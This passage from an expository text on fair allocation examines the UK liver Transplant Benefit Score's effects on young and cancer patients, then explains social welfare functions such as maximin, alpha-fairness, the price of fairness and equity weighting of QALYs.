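A patient group had pointed out the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. It wrote that the limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients", and that young adults would compete directly with everyone else on the list. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the developers may not have recognised how severe the effect was. They also note that public material about the scheme prominently lists its inputs, although the choice of target often matters more for fairness, as it did in the care-management algorithm.

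The predictions may be at fault as well as the limit. The older patients' score depends on the prediction that they would die much sooner on the waiting list than younger patients, although their blood tests were no worse. Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant, but the Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions less accurate.

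### Why cancer patients rarely received offers

Patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver, rarely received a liver under the TBS in roughly its first three years, excluding a break during the Covid-19 pandemic. The score predicted that they would live longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer.

The scheme used separate models for the two groups, so no single number in the formula looked wrong. The cancer model came from patients whose livers were otherwise working fairly well. Their median bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21, against 57 for the other group, and 96% of the cancer patients were living at home. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the better health of this group may explain the odd result. Each model could describe its own patients reasonably well and still give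 nonsense when the system subtracted, sorted and compared the two sets of scores. The fault becomes visible only when someone runs invented patients through both models.

The cancer model was also based on data from only 660 people, because the registry had no full data on tumours before 2009. Most people leave the list within two years because they die, get a transplant or become too ill for one, so few deaths were recorded after that. A survival curve falls only when someone in the data dies, so it stays flat when no deaths are recorded, even if that is because hardly anyone was left to observe.

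A flat stretch in the survival curve adds many days to the model's estimate. Suppose 70% of a group are alive after two years and the curve then stays flat until year five. For the last three years, the model predicts an average of 0.7 × 1,095, or about 770 days per patient. If survival really falls steadily from 70% to 10%, the correct figure is about 440. The model would understate the benefit of a transplant by 330 days, enough to move a patient far down the list.

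Missing follow-up distorts predictions more when the missing people differ from those who remain. Statisticians call this informative censoring. Until 2018, British centres tended to give livers to the patients in greatest need. The people at highest risk therefore left the waiting-list data just before they might have died, and the remaining data made waiting look safer than it was.

The developers tried to correct for it with inverse probability of censoring weighting, which gives extra weight to people who stayed on the list when others like them received transplants. If three of four similar patients get a liver, the one who remains counts as four. The method can work well when enough people remain. When almost everybody of a certain kind has left, a few patients represent a large group, and one death can move the whole curve. Weighting also cannot recover deaths from a period for which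 a registry has data on almost nobody. NHS Blood and Transplant found that its estimates had wide confidence intervals.

Narayanan and colleagues compare the cancer result with an older pneumonia model, which predicted that people with asthma had a lower risk of complications. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. In both cases, the model learned from records shaped by an earlier treatment policy. Allocation systems are especially prone to this problem because their training data always come from earlier allocations.

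The model's baseline survival curve depended on the year a patient joined the list, but the model had no estimates for anyone who joined after 2012. The developers assigned these patients to the earliest year in the data. A person who joined in 2018 therefore got the survival curve for 2006, or for 2009 if they had cancer. The position of the curve varied greatly with the year, so this apparently clerical choice affected who received a liver.

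### Fourteen simulations

NHS Blood and Transplant set up a group in 2019 to update the models, and by November 2021 the group had tested 14 versions. Each simulation used the 1,194 patients on the list in the scheme's first full financial year and the 559 donors whose livers became available to calculate which patient would have ranked first for each liver. The results paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), compares the versions on deaths, cancer patients' access and total years of life. Simulation 1 was the scheme then in force. The group recommended Simulation 14, which used newer data, kept only the statistically significant factors, and replaced the waiting-list baseline curves.

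| | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Livers for which a cancer patient came first | Total patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation 1 | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| Simulation 4 | 51 | 15 (3%) | 4,131 |
| Simulation 10 | 42 | 126 (23%) | 3,725 |
| Simulation 12 | 46 | 97 (17%) | 3,836 |
| Simulation 14 | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

Cancer patients made up 21% of the list. Moving from Simulation 1 to Simulation 14 put them first for 56 more livers and lowered the total by 200 patient-years, or 4.9%. This is a rough example of what a later section calls the price of fairness. Across all 14 versions, with small exceptions, the total fell as cancer patients came first more often.

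The two aims in the original brief, the fewest deaths and the longest survival, also conflicted. Simulation 10 had the fewest deaths, 42, but one of the lowest survival totals. Simulation 4 had the highest total but nine more deaths. A designer who sets both aims has to decide what to do when no single version achieves both.

The totals are less reliable than they look because the patient-years were modelled, not observed. To compare the versions on one scale, NHS Blood and Transplant calculated all the totals with the waiting-list model from Simulation 12, including its replacement curves. If cancer patients die sooner on the list than those curves imply, giving them livers loses fewer patient-years than the table suggests, and perhaps none. The total in Simulation 1 also averages about 3.4 years per patient, and the models stop at five years, so the total presumably leaves out later life,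 as the score does. Comparing the totals therefore could not reveal that the five-year limit disadvantages the young.

Simulation 12 did worse than Simulation 1 by 250 patient-years, even though the scale came from its own waiting-list model. One possible reason is that livers arrive one at a time. Giving each liver to the patient with the largest predicted gain would produce the largest total if all the livers came at once and everyone else got nothing. Over a year, a patient who misses one liver may get a later one, and the score does not account for that.

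The group considered more than the total when choosing a simulation, and in effect imposed a fairness constraint by hand. It ruled out Simulations 1, 2, 4 and 6 because cancer patients came first for less than 10% of livers, and Simulations 8 and 10 because they came first for more than their share of the list. Of the remaining versions based on registry data alone, the group preferred Simulation 9, but it still placed new patients in the earliest group of years, and its curves did not match what doctors saw in practice.

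The group then built new baseline curves from published research. For patients without cancer, it took the short-term death rate at a given severity and applied it day by day for five years. For patients with cancer, it used a study of people who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never received one. This was a reasonable way to make up for missing data, and the clinical argument for it doesn't depend on cancer patients' share of livers. But the group was judging the curves partly by who received livers under them. When one adjustment changes both a forecast and the distribution of organs, it is hard to tell whether it corrects a fact or reflects a decision about fairness. The group could have kept these decisions separate by setting an explicit minimum share for cancer patients.

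The recommended version helped cancer patients but left young patients somewhat worse off. The next table compares it with the transplants doctors actually carried out with the same donors.

| Age | Share of patients on the list | Share of actual transplants | Share in Simulation 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–39 | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| 40–59 | 49% | 44% | 40% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 38% | 45% |

The results paper attributes the shift to cancer patients being older and receiving higher priority. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because cancer patients received 16 more livers in the simulation than in practice, while people aged 60 and over received 39 more. Patients with autoimmune disease and with primary biliary cholangitis, a disease of the small bile ducts, lost the most places.

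NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. One factor in the new model was whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. The factor had passed the statistical test for inclusion, but seven months after the update NHS Blood and Transplant set it to zero.

### The case for the scheme

Allen and colleagues found that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse, which had been a risk because the scheme directs livers to sicker people. A monitoring report from NHS Blood and Transplant compared the 39 months before the change with the 39 months after it. The share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within three months of joining the list fell from 6% to 4%.

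The later figures are more mixed. In the ninety-month review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. So patients who joined in at least one of those years did no better than patients under the old system, though the pandemic disrupted transplants for part of this period. The review still found no significant change in survival at 90 days or one year after a transplant.

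These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from the score, because the UK introduced the score on the same day that it replaced regional lists with a national one. Under a national list, a liver can go to a very sick patient in an area with few donors. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this, together with a better estimate of need, explains the lives saved. A scheme with a national list and a simpler severity score might have done as well.

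The groups for whom the score worked worst also did not share in the early gains. In the 39-month comparison, deaths fell for every type of patient except those with liver cancer, and for every age group except 26 to 39.

The age effect can be defended on the grounds that older patients are more likely to die while they wait. In the year that the simulations used, 7% of patients in their sixties died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 2% of those in their forties. After the scheme began, a larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates evened out across the ages. Someone who thinks allocation should above all prevent deaths on the waiting list could call that a success. But a count of those deaths misses other harms to younger patients, such as years spent too ill to work or start a family.

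Some critics have overstated the exclusion of the young. Narayanan and colleagues quote Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the TBS, as the patients who would benefit most. Another 285, more than two-thirds of the total, had received one by other routes. These figures refute the claim that young people can't get a liver through the score, but they don't show that the young get a fair chance, because they leave out how many were waiting, for how long, and how ill they had to become first.

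Some of the other routes are also less attractive. Livers from donors who died after their hearts stopped carry about twice the risk of failing, according to the allocation policy. Centres choose who receives these livers, so doctors can use them to help people who rank too low nationally to be offered one. *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's 2025 response to proposals for the scheme, calls this route "a lifeline" for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease often diagnosed in patients in their twenties or thirties. But if doctors have to use riskier organs to make up for the ranking's results, the ranking is probably flawed.

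### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the whole scheme in 2024 and 2025, including the choice between need, utility and benefit. In a joint submission, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations argued that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people and that more long-term data now exist. The score treats a day in poor health as equal to a day in good health, and the organisations asked for quality of life to count as well. One patient, who had waited more than three years, described "existing" on a sofa, with no job or social life.

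The review committee's draft recommendations of September 2025, as PSC Support reports them, would replace much of the scheme. The committee proposed a score based on need that includes quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD. Age should not enter the new score as an unadjusted variable. Cancer and variant syndromes would join a single system with standard "exception points", which are fixed additions to the score for diagnoses whose seriousness blood tests understate. Patients could appeal against their priority. The existing National Appeals Panel does not offer this safeguard, because it considers people who fall outside the criteria for joining the list (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation*). The committee also wanted a score calculator for patients and doctors.

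Returning to need would change few patients' places in the order, because the prediction of survival after transplant hardly affected it in the Edinburgh results. It would also avoid having to choose a time limit for life after surgery. The treatment of age matters more. If older people at the same severity really do die sooner, a model that ignores age will underrate their need. If the difference comes mostly from thin or biased records, a model that includes age will reproduce the bias. The word "unadjusted" lets the committee's successors decide, but they will need better follow-up to decide well.

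A new need score could repeat the earlier mistake with a different proxy. PSC Support agrees with the committee that the risk of death does not adequately capture need and that doctors lack validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. Until such tools exist, the score will depend mostly on blood tests. Exception points can correct the score for groups it is already known to misjudge.

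The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the TBS. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its work and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe was one of the Edinburgh study's researchers and had sat on the group that chose Simulation 14. PSC Support had good reason to press for speed, because changes that NHS Blood and Transplant had agreed had still not been implemented after more than five years.

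The score is used for livers from donors after brain death, and there are fewer of these donors than there were. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) record 636 in the year to March 2026, down from 785 four years earlier, while donors after circulatory death rose from 612 to 793. PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors after circulatory death until the new system has been shown not to disadvantage anyone unfairly.

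## Combining individual benefits into one objective

A prediction of benefit covers one person at a time, but most allocations help some people at the expense of others. The choice of social welfare function W can therefore change who gets the resource even when the predictions stay the same. For example, a transplant would raise the days alive over five years from 100 to 1,000 for Ruth and from 400 to 1,500 for Sam, two of the invented liver patients. If W adds up the two patients' days, Sam gets the liver, because he would gain 200 more days than Ruth. If W multiplies them, Ruth gets it, because 1,000 × 400 is more than 100 × 1,500.

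A nurse-day adds 4 units of health at clinic A and 1 at clinic B, so every rota that uses all ten days satisfies uA/4 + uB = 10, where uA and uB are the clinics' benefits.

### The total and the worst-off

The plain sum is W = u1 + u2 + … + un, where n is the number of people or groups. It expresses the utilitarian idea that a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Maximizing this sum gives the clinics 40 and 0.

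Maximin uses only the smallest benefit, so W = min(u1, …, un). As long as A gains more than B, moving nurse time to B raises the minimum, so the best rota gives both clinics the same benefit. If A gets x days, this means 4x = 10 − x. A therefore gets 2 days and B gets 8, and each clinic gains 8 units.

Maximin comes from philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequality only where it improves the position of the worst-off. Rawls imagined people agreeing on rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He argued that nobody could rationally accept ending up at the bottom unless the person at the bottom would be even worse off under any other rules. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the utilitarian sum. He argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average benefit.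 Someone equally likely to live near either clinic can expect 20 units from the rota of 40 and 0, but only 8 from the rota of 8 and 8. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree largely about whether it is reasonable to gamble on one's place in society.

Maximin can devote almost all of a resource to a tiny gain. Suppose the road to clinic B gets worse, so that a nurse-day there adds only 0.1 units. Maximin then allocates about 9.8 of the ten days to B, and each clinic gains just under 1 unit. Clinic A would have gained 40 units from all ten days. The same thing happens in a hospital when one patient has an incurable disease that absorbs money with little effect. A defender of Rawls can reply that, as Chen and Hooker note in their guide, he intended the principle only for the design of social institutions, and only for goods that any rational person would want.

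If a designer caps what one party can receive, maximin can waste resources. With the original figures, if clinic B has room for only 5 nurse-days, the highest possible minimum is 5 units, which clinic A reaches with 1.25 days. Giving A the other 3.75 days would not raise the minimum, so a maximin system may leave them unused.

The lexicographic extension, called leximax, solves this problem. It first makes the smallest benefit as large as possible, then the second smallest without reducing the smallest, and so on. With the cap on B, leximax gives A all five remaining days, for benefits of 20 and 5. Without the cap, it gives 8 and 8, as maximin does, so it does not limit how much others lose when one person is very hard to help.

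### Proportional fairness and alpha-fairness

Proportional fairness maximises the product of the benefits, W = u1 × u2 × … × un, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms. In a proportionally fair allocation, no change would produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. For the clinics, this allocation is 5 days each, with benefits of 20 for A and 5 for B. Moving one day from A to B would raise B's benefit from 5 to 6 and lower A's from 20 to 16, so B would gain 20% and A would lose 20%.

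Engineers use this rule to share bandwidth in communication networks, and economists know it as the Nash bargaining solution. John Nash showed in 1950 that it is the only rule for two bargainers that satisfies a short list of axioms. Under one axiom, changing the units of a party's benefit must not change the result. Because of this, the clinics get equal numbers of days even though a day at A achieves four times as much.

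Chen and Hooker doubt that this axiom suits questions of fairness, because it excludes the comparisons between people that fairness seems to require. They also point out that the rule multiplies the gains over what each side would have if bargaining failed. Suppose that without an agreement A would keep five nurse-days and B would have none. The rule then gives A 7.5 days and B 2.5, so A's initial advantage carries over into the supposedly fair result.

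Alpha-fairness puts the sum, proportional fairness and maximin into one family:

W = (u1^(1−α) + … + un^(1−α)) / (1 − α), or the sum of the logarithms when α = 1

The number α (alpha) is zero or more. At zero the formula is the plain sum, and as α grows without limit the result approaches maximin.

To derive the split for the clinics, write x for the days at A, so that uA = 4x and uB = 10 − x. At the best rota, moving a little time between the clinics leaves W unchanged. Setting the derivative of W with respect to x to zero gives

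4 × uA^(−α) = uB^(−α), so uA/uB = 4^(1/α)

For α = 1 the ratio is 4, so uA = 4uB. Substituting this into uA/4 + uB = 10 gives uB = 5 and uA = 20. For α = 2 the ratio is 2, which gives uB ≈ 6.7 and uA ≈ 13.3. The last column of the table shows the price of fairness, which is the share of the largest possible total that is lost under the rule.

| Rule | Days at A and B | Benefits at A and B | Total | Price of fairness |
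|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (α = 0) | 10 and 0 | 40 and 0 | 40 | 0 |
| α = 0.5 | 8 and 2 | 32 and 2 | 34 | 15% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 5 and 5 | 20 and 5 | 25 | 37.5% |
| α = 2 | 3.3 and 6.7 | 13.3 and 6.7 | 20 | 50% |
| Maximin | 2 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 16 | 60% |

With α = 0.5, the system gives clinic A 8 days and clinic B 2, a rota that no fixed weight on B could single out. B is not guaranteed those two days. If an outbreak raised the gain at A to 40 units per nurse-day, B's share would fall to about a quarter of a day. With α = 1, the outbreak would not change the rota. With α = 2, the system would move nurses away from the outbreak, cutting A's share from 3.3 days to 1.4, because A could still benefit more than B with fewer nurses.

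That last result is perverse, partly because the example counts only the benefit the nurses add, so the formula leaves out how ill the people near A have become. A rule that gives priority to the worse off must take into account how people end up as well as how much they gain. The same problem would arise with Ruth and Sam if their benefit were only the days gained. Whoever missed the liver would score zero, so the product would be zero whichever patient got it.

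### Whether alpha has a natural value

The most common complaint about alpha-fairness is that nobody knows what value α should have. Chen and Hooker accept that α sets a rate of exchange. If one person has uj units of benefit and a worse-off person has ui, one more unit for the worse-off person is worth (uj/ui)^α units of the other's benefit. For example, if one clinic has 20 units and another has 5, one more unit at the ​worse-off clinic is worth 4 units at the better-off one when α is 1, and 16 when α is 2. But Chen and Hooker see no other way to interpret α, and so no obvious way to choose its value for a given application.

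The exchange rate gives people something concrete to judge, and a later section covers how to elicit it. The value matters because it can change who receives the liver, which goes to Ruth instead of Sam once α rises above about 0.3.

Chen and Hooker also object that when α is 1 or more, the function can score a very unequal division at least as high as an equal one. With α = 1, benefits of 10 and 10 score the same as 1 and 100, or 0.1 and 1,000. With α = 2, they score the same as 6 and 30, and the poorer party's benefit could fall almost to 5 with no change in the score if the other party's were large enough.

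They point out that this does not happen when α is below 1. But a smaller α has a fault that seems at least as serious. With α = 0.5, benefits of 10 and 10 tie with 0 and 40, so the system would leave one party with nothing in exchange for a fairly modest gain to the other. When α is 1 or more, no finite gain to one party can justify leaving the other with nothing. Someone who worries mainly about destitution should probably prefer these larger values, despite the ties with extreme wealth.

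### The price of fairness

Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the price of fairness in 2011:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) / largest possible total

They also proved that, with n parties, the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n and the price of maximin is at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Number of parties | Highest price of proportional fairness | Highest price of maximin |
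|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The high prices of fairness arise when a few people are cheap to help and many are expensive. Suppose a hospital has $10,000. Ten patients each need a treatment costing $1,000, and ninety each need one costing $10,000. Full treatment is worth 1 unit to anyone, and partial spending brings a proportional part of it. To maximize the sum, the hospital treats the ten cheaper patients, for a total of 10 units. Under proportional fairness, it spends $100 on each of the hundred patients, which gives the ten 0.1 units each and the ninety 0.01 each. The total is then 1.9 units, which is 81% less than 10 and matches the price in the table.

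These limits assume that every party could gain the same amount if it had the whole resource to itself. The two clinics exceed the limits, with a price of 37.5% under proportional fairness and 60% under maximin, because clinic A could gain 40 units and clinic B only 10. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) extends the result to unequal cases. For two parties with maximum benefits of 40 and 10, the highest possible price of proportional fairness is 37.5%, which is the clinics' price. The paper also lowers the limit for two parties with equal maximums from 8.6% to 6.7%.

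Rescaling the benefits so that each clinic's maximum is 1 changes the price of fairness but nothing for the patients. Each day then adds 0.1 at either clinic, so every full rota has the same total and the price of an even split falls from 37.5% to zero. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* accepts rescaling where the numbers represent only each party's preferences among the options, but rejects it for QALYs, money and hours of delay, which have a meaning of their own. Anyone who quotes a price of fairness should therefore say what unit the benefits are in.

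The proofs also assume that the set of possible benefits is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that if two outcomes are possible, so is any mixture of them. Allocating nurse time nearly satisfies this, but allocating whole livers doesn't unless the system uses lotteries.

These are worst cases, and the actual price of fairness is often lower. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, earlier research found that it was small in the standard model of kidney exchange, which arranges donor swaps among patients whose own donors are incompatible with them.

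The worst cases can still help with choosing α. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) derives them for the whole alpha-fair family. As the number of parties n grows, the guaranteed share of the largest possible total shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)). The worst-off party's guaranteed benefit, as a share of what it could have had, shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α). Raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the guarantee for the total, by changing the first exponent from −1/2 to −2/3, and raises the guarantee for the worst-off party, by changing the second from −1 to −1/2. A manager can plot both guarantees against α and look for a value beyond which more fairness reduces the guaranteed total too much.

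This partly answers the complaint that α has no natural value, though the manager still has to decide how much of the total to give up. The manager could also draw the curves from past data, which would describe the actual problem better. Bertsimas and colleagues prefer the general curves when strong interests compete. In their case study, airlines compete for landing slots during bad weather, and it would be hard to get them to accept a balance that depended on each day's data.

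### Inequality measures

Some designers try to write fairness into the objective by measuring inequality directly. The Gini coefficient, best known from statistics on income, adds up the differences between all pairs and divides by the number of parties times the total:

G = (sum of |ui − uj| over all pairs) / (n × total benefit)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same benefit, and with two parties it can be at most 0.5. For the clinics, the rota with benefits of 40 and 0 has a coefficient of 0.5, the one with 20 and 5 has 0.3, and the one with 8 and 8 has 0.

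Benefits of 4 and 4 also have a Gini coefficient of 0. A system that only minimises the coefficient therefore chooses 4 and 4 over 20 and 5, although both clinics lose. Philosophers call this levelling down. The coefficient of variation and the Hoover index, which is the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal, also reach their best value at 4 and 4. The Gini coefficient also gives no special priority to the poor. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that a transfer between millionaires can improve it as much as one that helps the very poor.

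The usual response is to combine the inequality measure with the total. For a food bank that collects and distributes donations, Eisenhandler and Tzur multiplied the total by 1 − G. With two parties, this is the same as subtracting half the gap from the total. This objective rules out levelling down, because 20 and 5 score 17.5 while 4 and 4 score 8. But 40 and 0 score 20, so clinic B still gets no nurse even though the objective penalizes inequality.

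A weighted mixture of the total and the minimum is just as abrupt. If the minimum has a weight of λ and the total has a weight of 1 − λ, the clinics get 40 and 0 when λ is below 0.75, and 8 and 8 when it is above 0.75. At 0.75, those two rotas tie with every rota between them. Alpha-fairness moves smoothly between the two rotas because its contours are curved.

Chen and Hooker consider inequality measures appropriate where equality is itself the goal, as it might be when colleagues share a burden. These measures are also useful for describing an allocation chosen on other grounds. The next section covers the Atkinson index, which builds a chosen degree of concern for the worse off into the measurement.

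### A limit on what helping the worst-off may cost

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, wanted a rule that would help the worst-off unless doing so took too much from everyone else. Their rule has a single parameter, Δ (delta), in the same units as benefit. For two people:

W = 2 × min(u1, u2) + Δ, if the gap between them is at most Δ

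W = u1 + u2, if the gap is larger

The added Δ makes the two formulas agree when the gap between the patients is exactly Δ. Suppose Δ is 5 years of life, and two patients could have 10 years each. An alternative would give the first patient 9 years and the second 13. The equal division scores 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 and the alternative scores 2 × 9 + 5 = 23, so the system keeps the equal division. If the alternative instead gives the second patient 30 years, the gap is more than 5 and the score is 9 + 30 = 39, so the system accepts the first patient's loss of a year. Starting from an equal division, the system accepts one patient's loss whenever the other patient's gain exceeds that loss by more than Δ.

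The rule stops protecting the worst-off once the gap gets large. This makes sense if a large gap is a sign that closing it would take a lot of resources, as it is when one patient is extremely hard to treat. But the rule sets no limit on how far the worst-off can fall. For the clinics, the rota of 8 and 8 scores 16 + Δ, and the rota of 40 and 0 scores 40 if Δ is no more than 40. Clinic B therefore gets nothing whenever Δ is below 24.

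Chen and Hooker also describe the reverse rule, which maximises the total until inequality becomes too great and then stops counting extra benefit for anyone more than Δ above the lowest. With Δ = 15, the clinics would get 20 and 5. This rule seems better suited to a service that wants to limit gaps, and the Hooker-Williams rule to one that wants to limit the sacrifice made for the hardest cases.

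For more than two people, the Hooker-Williams rule becomes

W = (n − 1)Δ + n × umin + the sum of every amount by which someone exceeds umin + Δ

where umin is the lowest benefit. Everyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as if they were exactly as badly off as that person, which gives the lowest benefit extra weight. It also means that their actual benefits make no difference to the score. Suppose three people have 0, 2 and 2 units and Δ is 3. Raising the second and third people to 3 units each, or reducing them to nothing, leaves W the same.

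The rule can penalise a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one. With Δ = 3, benefits of 0, 2 and 6 score 9. If the third person gives a unit to the second, making the benefits 0, 3 and 5, the score falls to 8, because the second person's gain doesn't count. Chen and Hooker reply that the rule never penalises a transfer that takes equally from everyone above some level and gives equally to everyone below some lower level, which is a weaker condition.

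### Chen and Hooker's revision

Chen and Hooker keep Δ but replace maximin with leximax. The system solves a series of problems. The first uses the Hooker-Williams function and fixes the lowest benefit. The next fixes the second lowest, using a function that gives the person who receives it more weight than people who are well off but still counts the others. This continues, with less extra weight at each step, until the next benefit is more than Δ above the lowest. The system then maximises the total.

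Anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as disadvantaged and gets some priority. If Δ is 2 QALYs, this group includes everyone who ends up within two healthy years of the worst-off person. Setting Δ to zero gives the plain sum, and a large enough Δ gives pure leximax.

Chen and Hooker tested the revision on a problem that Hooker and Williams had used, with 33 groups of patients and a budget too small to treat them all. The treatments were pacemakers, hip replacements, heart valve replacements, heart bypass surgery, heart and kidney transplants, and kidney dialysis. Each group was treated entirely or not at all. Benefit again included the QALYs a patient would have without treatment. Chen and Hooker warn that the costs and clinical data are out of date, so the results are not advice about which treatments to fund.

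Maximizing the plain sum of benefits funded everything except dialysis, which is expensive because treatment continues indefinitely. As Δ rose, money moved from bypass surgery to dialysis, whose patients are the worst off without treatment. The table compares the two rules, both with a tie-breaking term.

| Δ, in QALYs | Dialysis groups treated, of 12: original rule | Average QALYs: original rule | Dialysis groups treated, of 12: revision | Average QALYs: revision |
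|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.54 | 10 | 7.23 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.43 | 12 | 6.94 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.06 | 12 | 6.61 |
| 14 | 12 | 7.03 | 12 | 5.94 |
| 16 | 10 | 7.19 | 12 | 6.31 |

Under the revision, a Δ of one QALY was enough to treat ten of the twelve dialysis groups, which reduced the total by about 4%. A policy maker can infer from this that most dialysis patients are almost as badly off as anyone. This was hard to see under the original rule, which treated most of them only when Δ was above 5. The most seriously ill bypass patients also mostly kept their surgery under the revision.

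At Δ = 14, the price of fairness reached 21%. By then the allocation included no pacemakers, although they are relatively cheap, because pacemaker patients do better without treatment than any other patients. Maximin has the same fault, and leximax does not remove it.

In the last rows, the average rises again, from 5.94 to 6.31, as Δ increases from 14 to 16. Chen and Hooker judge the results above about 14.5 to be better than those just below it in both efficiency and equity. Treatments go to whole groups or not at all, so a small change in Δ can cause a jump in either direction. Running the whole range and comparing the allocations is therefore safer than fixing a value in advance because it sounds reasonable. Hooker and Williams suggest doing this with typical cases, then keeping the chosen Δ for later budget decisions so that people don't have to renegotiate the compromise each time.

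### Ties between allocations

Several allocations that treat people very differently can tie for an objective's highest score. With a weight of 4 on clinic B, for example, all ten nurse-days at A tied with all ten at B. The software still has to return one allocation, and which one may depend on the order in which someone entered the clinics. Common methods for linear problems also stop at a corner of the feasible set, where one clinic gets everything. If the software runs the same way every week, the same clinic gets no nurse-days every week.

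The Hooker-Williams rule produces many such ties, because benefits within Δ of the lowest don't affect its score. Leximax and the revised rule produce fewer, but Chen and Hooker still found some. They write that without a tie-break, the solution is "a random choice among the optima".

They add the total benefit to the objective, multiplied by a number so small that the total matters only when allocations would otherwise tie. This makes the results more consistent, but it is also an ethical choice. In the original hospital study, the same tie-break made the rule almost utilitarian at high values of Δ, because the rule protected the worst-off patient and then used the total to choose among the many remaining ties. A designer who wanted fairness among the other disadvantaged patients would have needed a different tie-break, such as leximax. When two people have identical claims, a lottery may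 be fairer than any formula.

Alpha-fairness with α above zero avoids much of this. When the possible benefits form a convex set, only one distribution of benefits can achieve the highest score, though several allocations of resources may produce it.

*On the Resolution of Ties in Fair Convex Allocation Problems* (Singh, 2025) tests a tie-breaking method on a model of vaccine distribution in Texas during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. A tie here means that two groups with different priorities end up with the same share of people vaccinated, even though the model has only one best set of coverage levels. Singh worries that officials would struggle to explain why different priorities led to identical results.

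The model minimises a weighted sum of squared shortfalls in coverage. Singh's remedy adds a small penalty that grows without limit as two groups' coverage levels approach each other, which forces them apart. The table shows a run with unequal weights, where a higher weight means higher priority.

| Group | Weight | Coverage before the doses | Coverage in the original model | Coverage with the penalty |
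|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 0–3 | 0.767 | 15.5% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| Ages 4–24 | 0.702 | 71.6% | 73.1% | 72.9% |
| High-risk adults, 25–64 | 0.806 | 52.2% | 64.0% | 64.7% |
| Pregnant women | 1.079 | 53.8% | 73.1% | 66.7% |
| Infant caregivers | 0.677 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 74.7% |

The penalty separated pregnant women from people aged 4 to 24, but in the wrong direction. Pregnant women had the highest weight, yet their coverage fell by more than 6 percentage points and ended below that of two groups with lower weights. Coverage of infant caregivers, who had the lowest weight, rose by 2 points. Singh explains that the method changes coverage for whichever group adds least to the original objective, and pregnant women were the smallest group. He regards this as respecting the model's priorities, but this seems doubtful because a group's needs are not less urgent when the group is smaller. The penalty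 also produced the same coverage levels, to three decimal places, when all the weights were equal, which suggests that it overrode the weights.

The original tie was less of a problem than it seemed. Another of Singh's examples divides 30 doses between two groups of 100 people. One group has 10% coverage and twice the weight of the other, which has 40%. The model gives all 30 doses to the group with the higher weight, and both groups end at 40%. Officials could explain the equal coverage by publishing each group's starting coverage and the number of doses it received. If they want pregnant women to end with higher coverage, they can raise that group's weight or set a minimum for its coverage.

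## Weighting health gains by severity and disadvantage

Health agencies mostly divide money between treatments, usually to maximize the unweighted sum of QALYs. This objective draws the same complaint as the rota that left clinic B without a nurse. Some agencies have responded by multiplying health gains by a larger number when they go to people who are severely ill or socially disadvantaged. Economists call this multiplier an equity weight.

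### Getting the most QALYs from a budget

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the health service in England and Wales should fund. It scores health on a scale where 0 means being dead and 1 means perfect health. Patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D. A "value set", based on surveys of the public, converts the answers into a score.

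Suppose a drug costs £30,000 more than current care. With current care, a patient lives three years at a quality of 0.5, which is 1.5 QALYs. With the drug, the patient lives five years at 0.7, which is 3.5 QALYs. The drug gains 2 QALYs, at £15,000 each. An agency that knew the cost per QALY of every treatment could fund the cheapest QALYs first until the money ran out. As long as it could fund a treatment for some patients and not others, no other plan would produce more QALYs for the same money.

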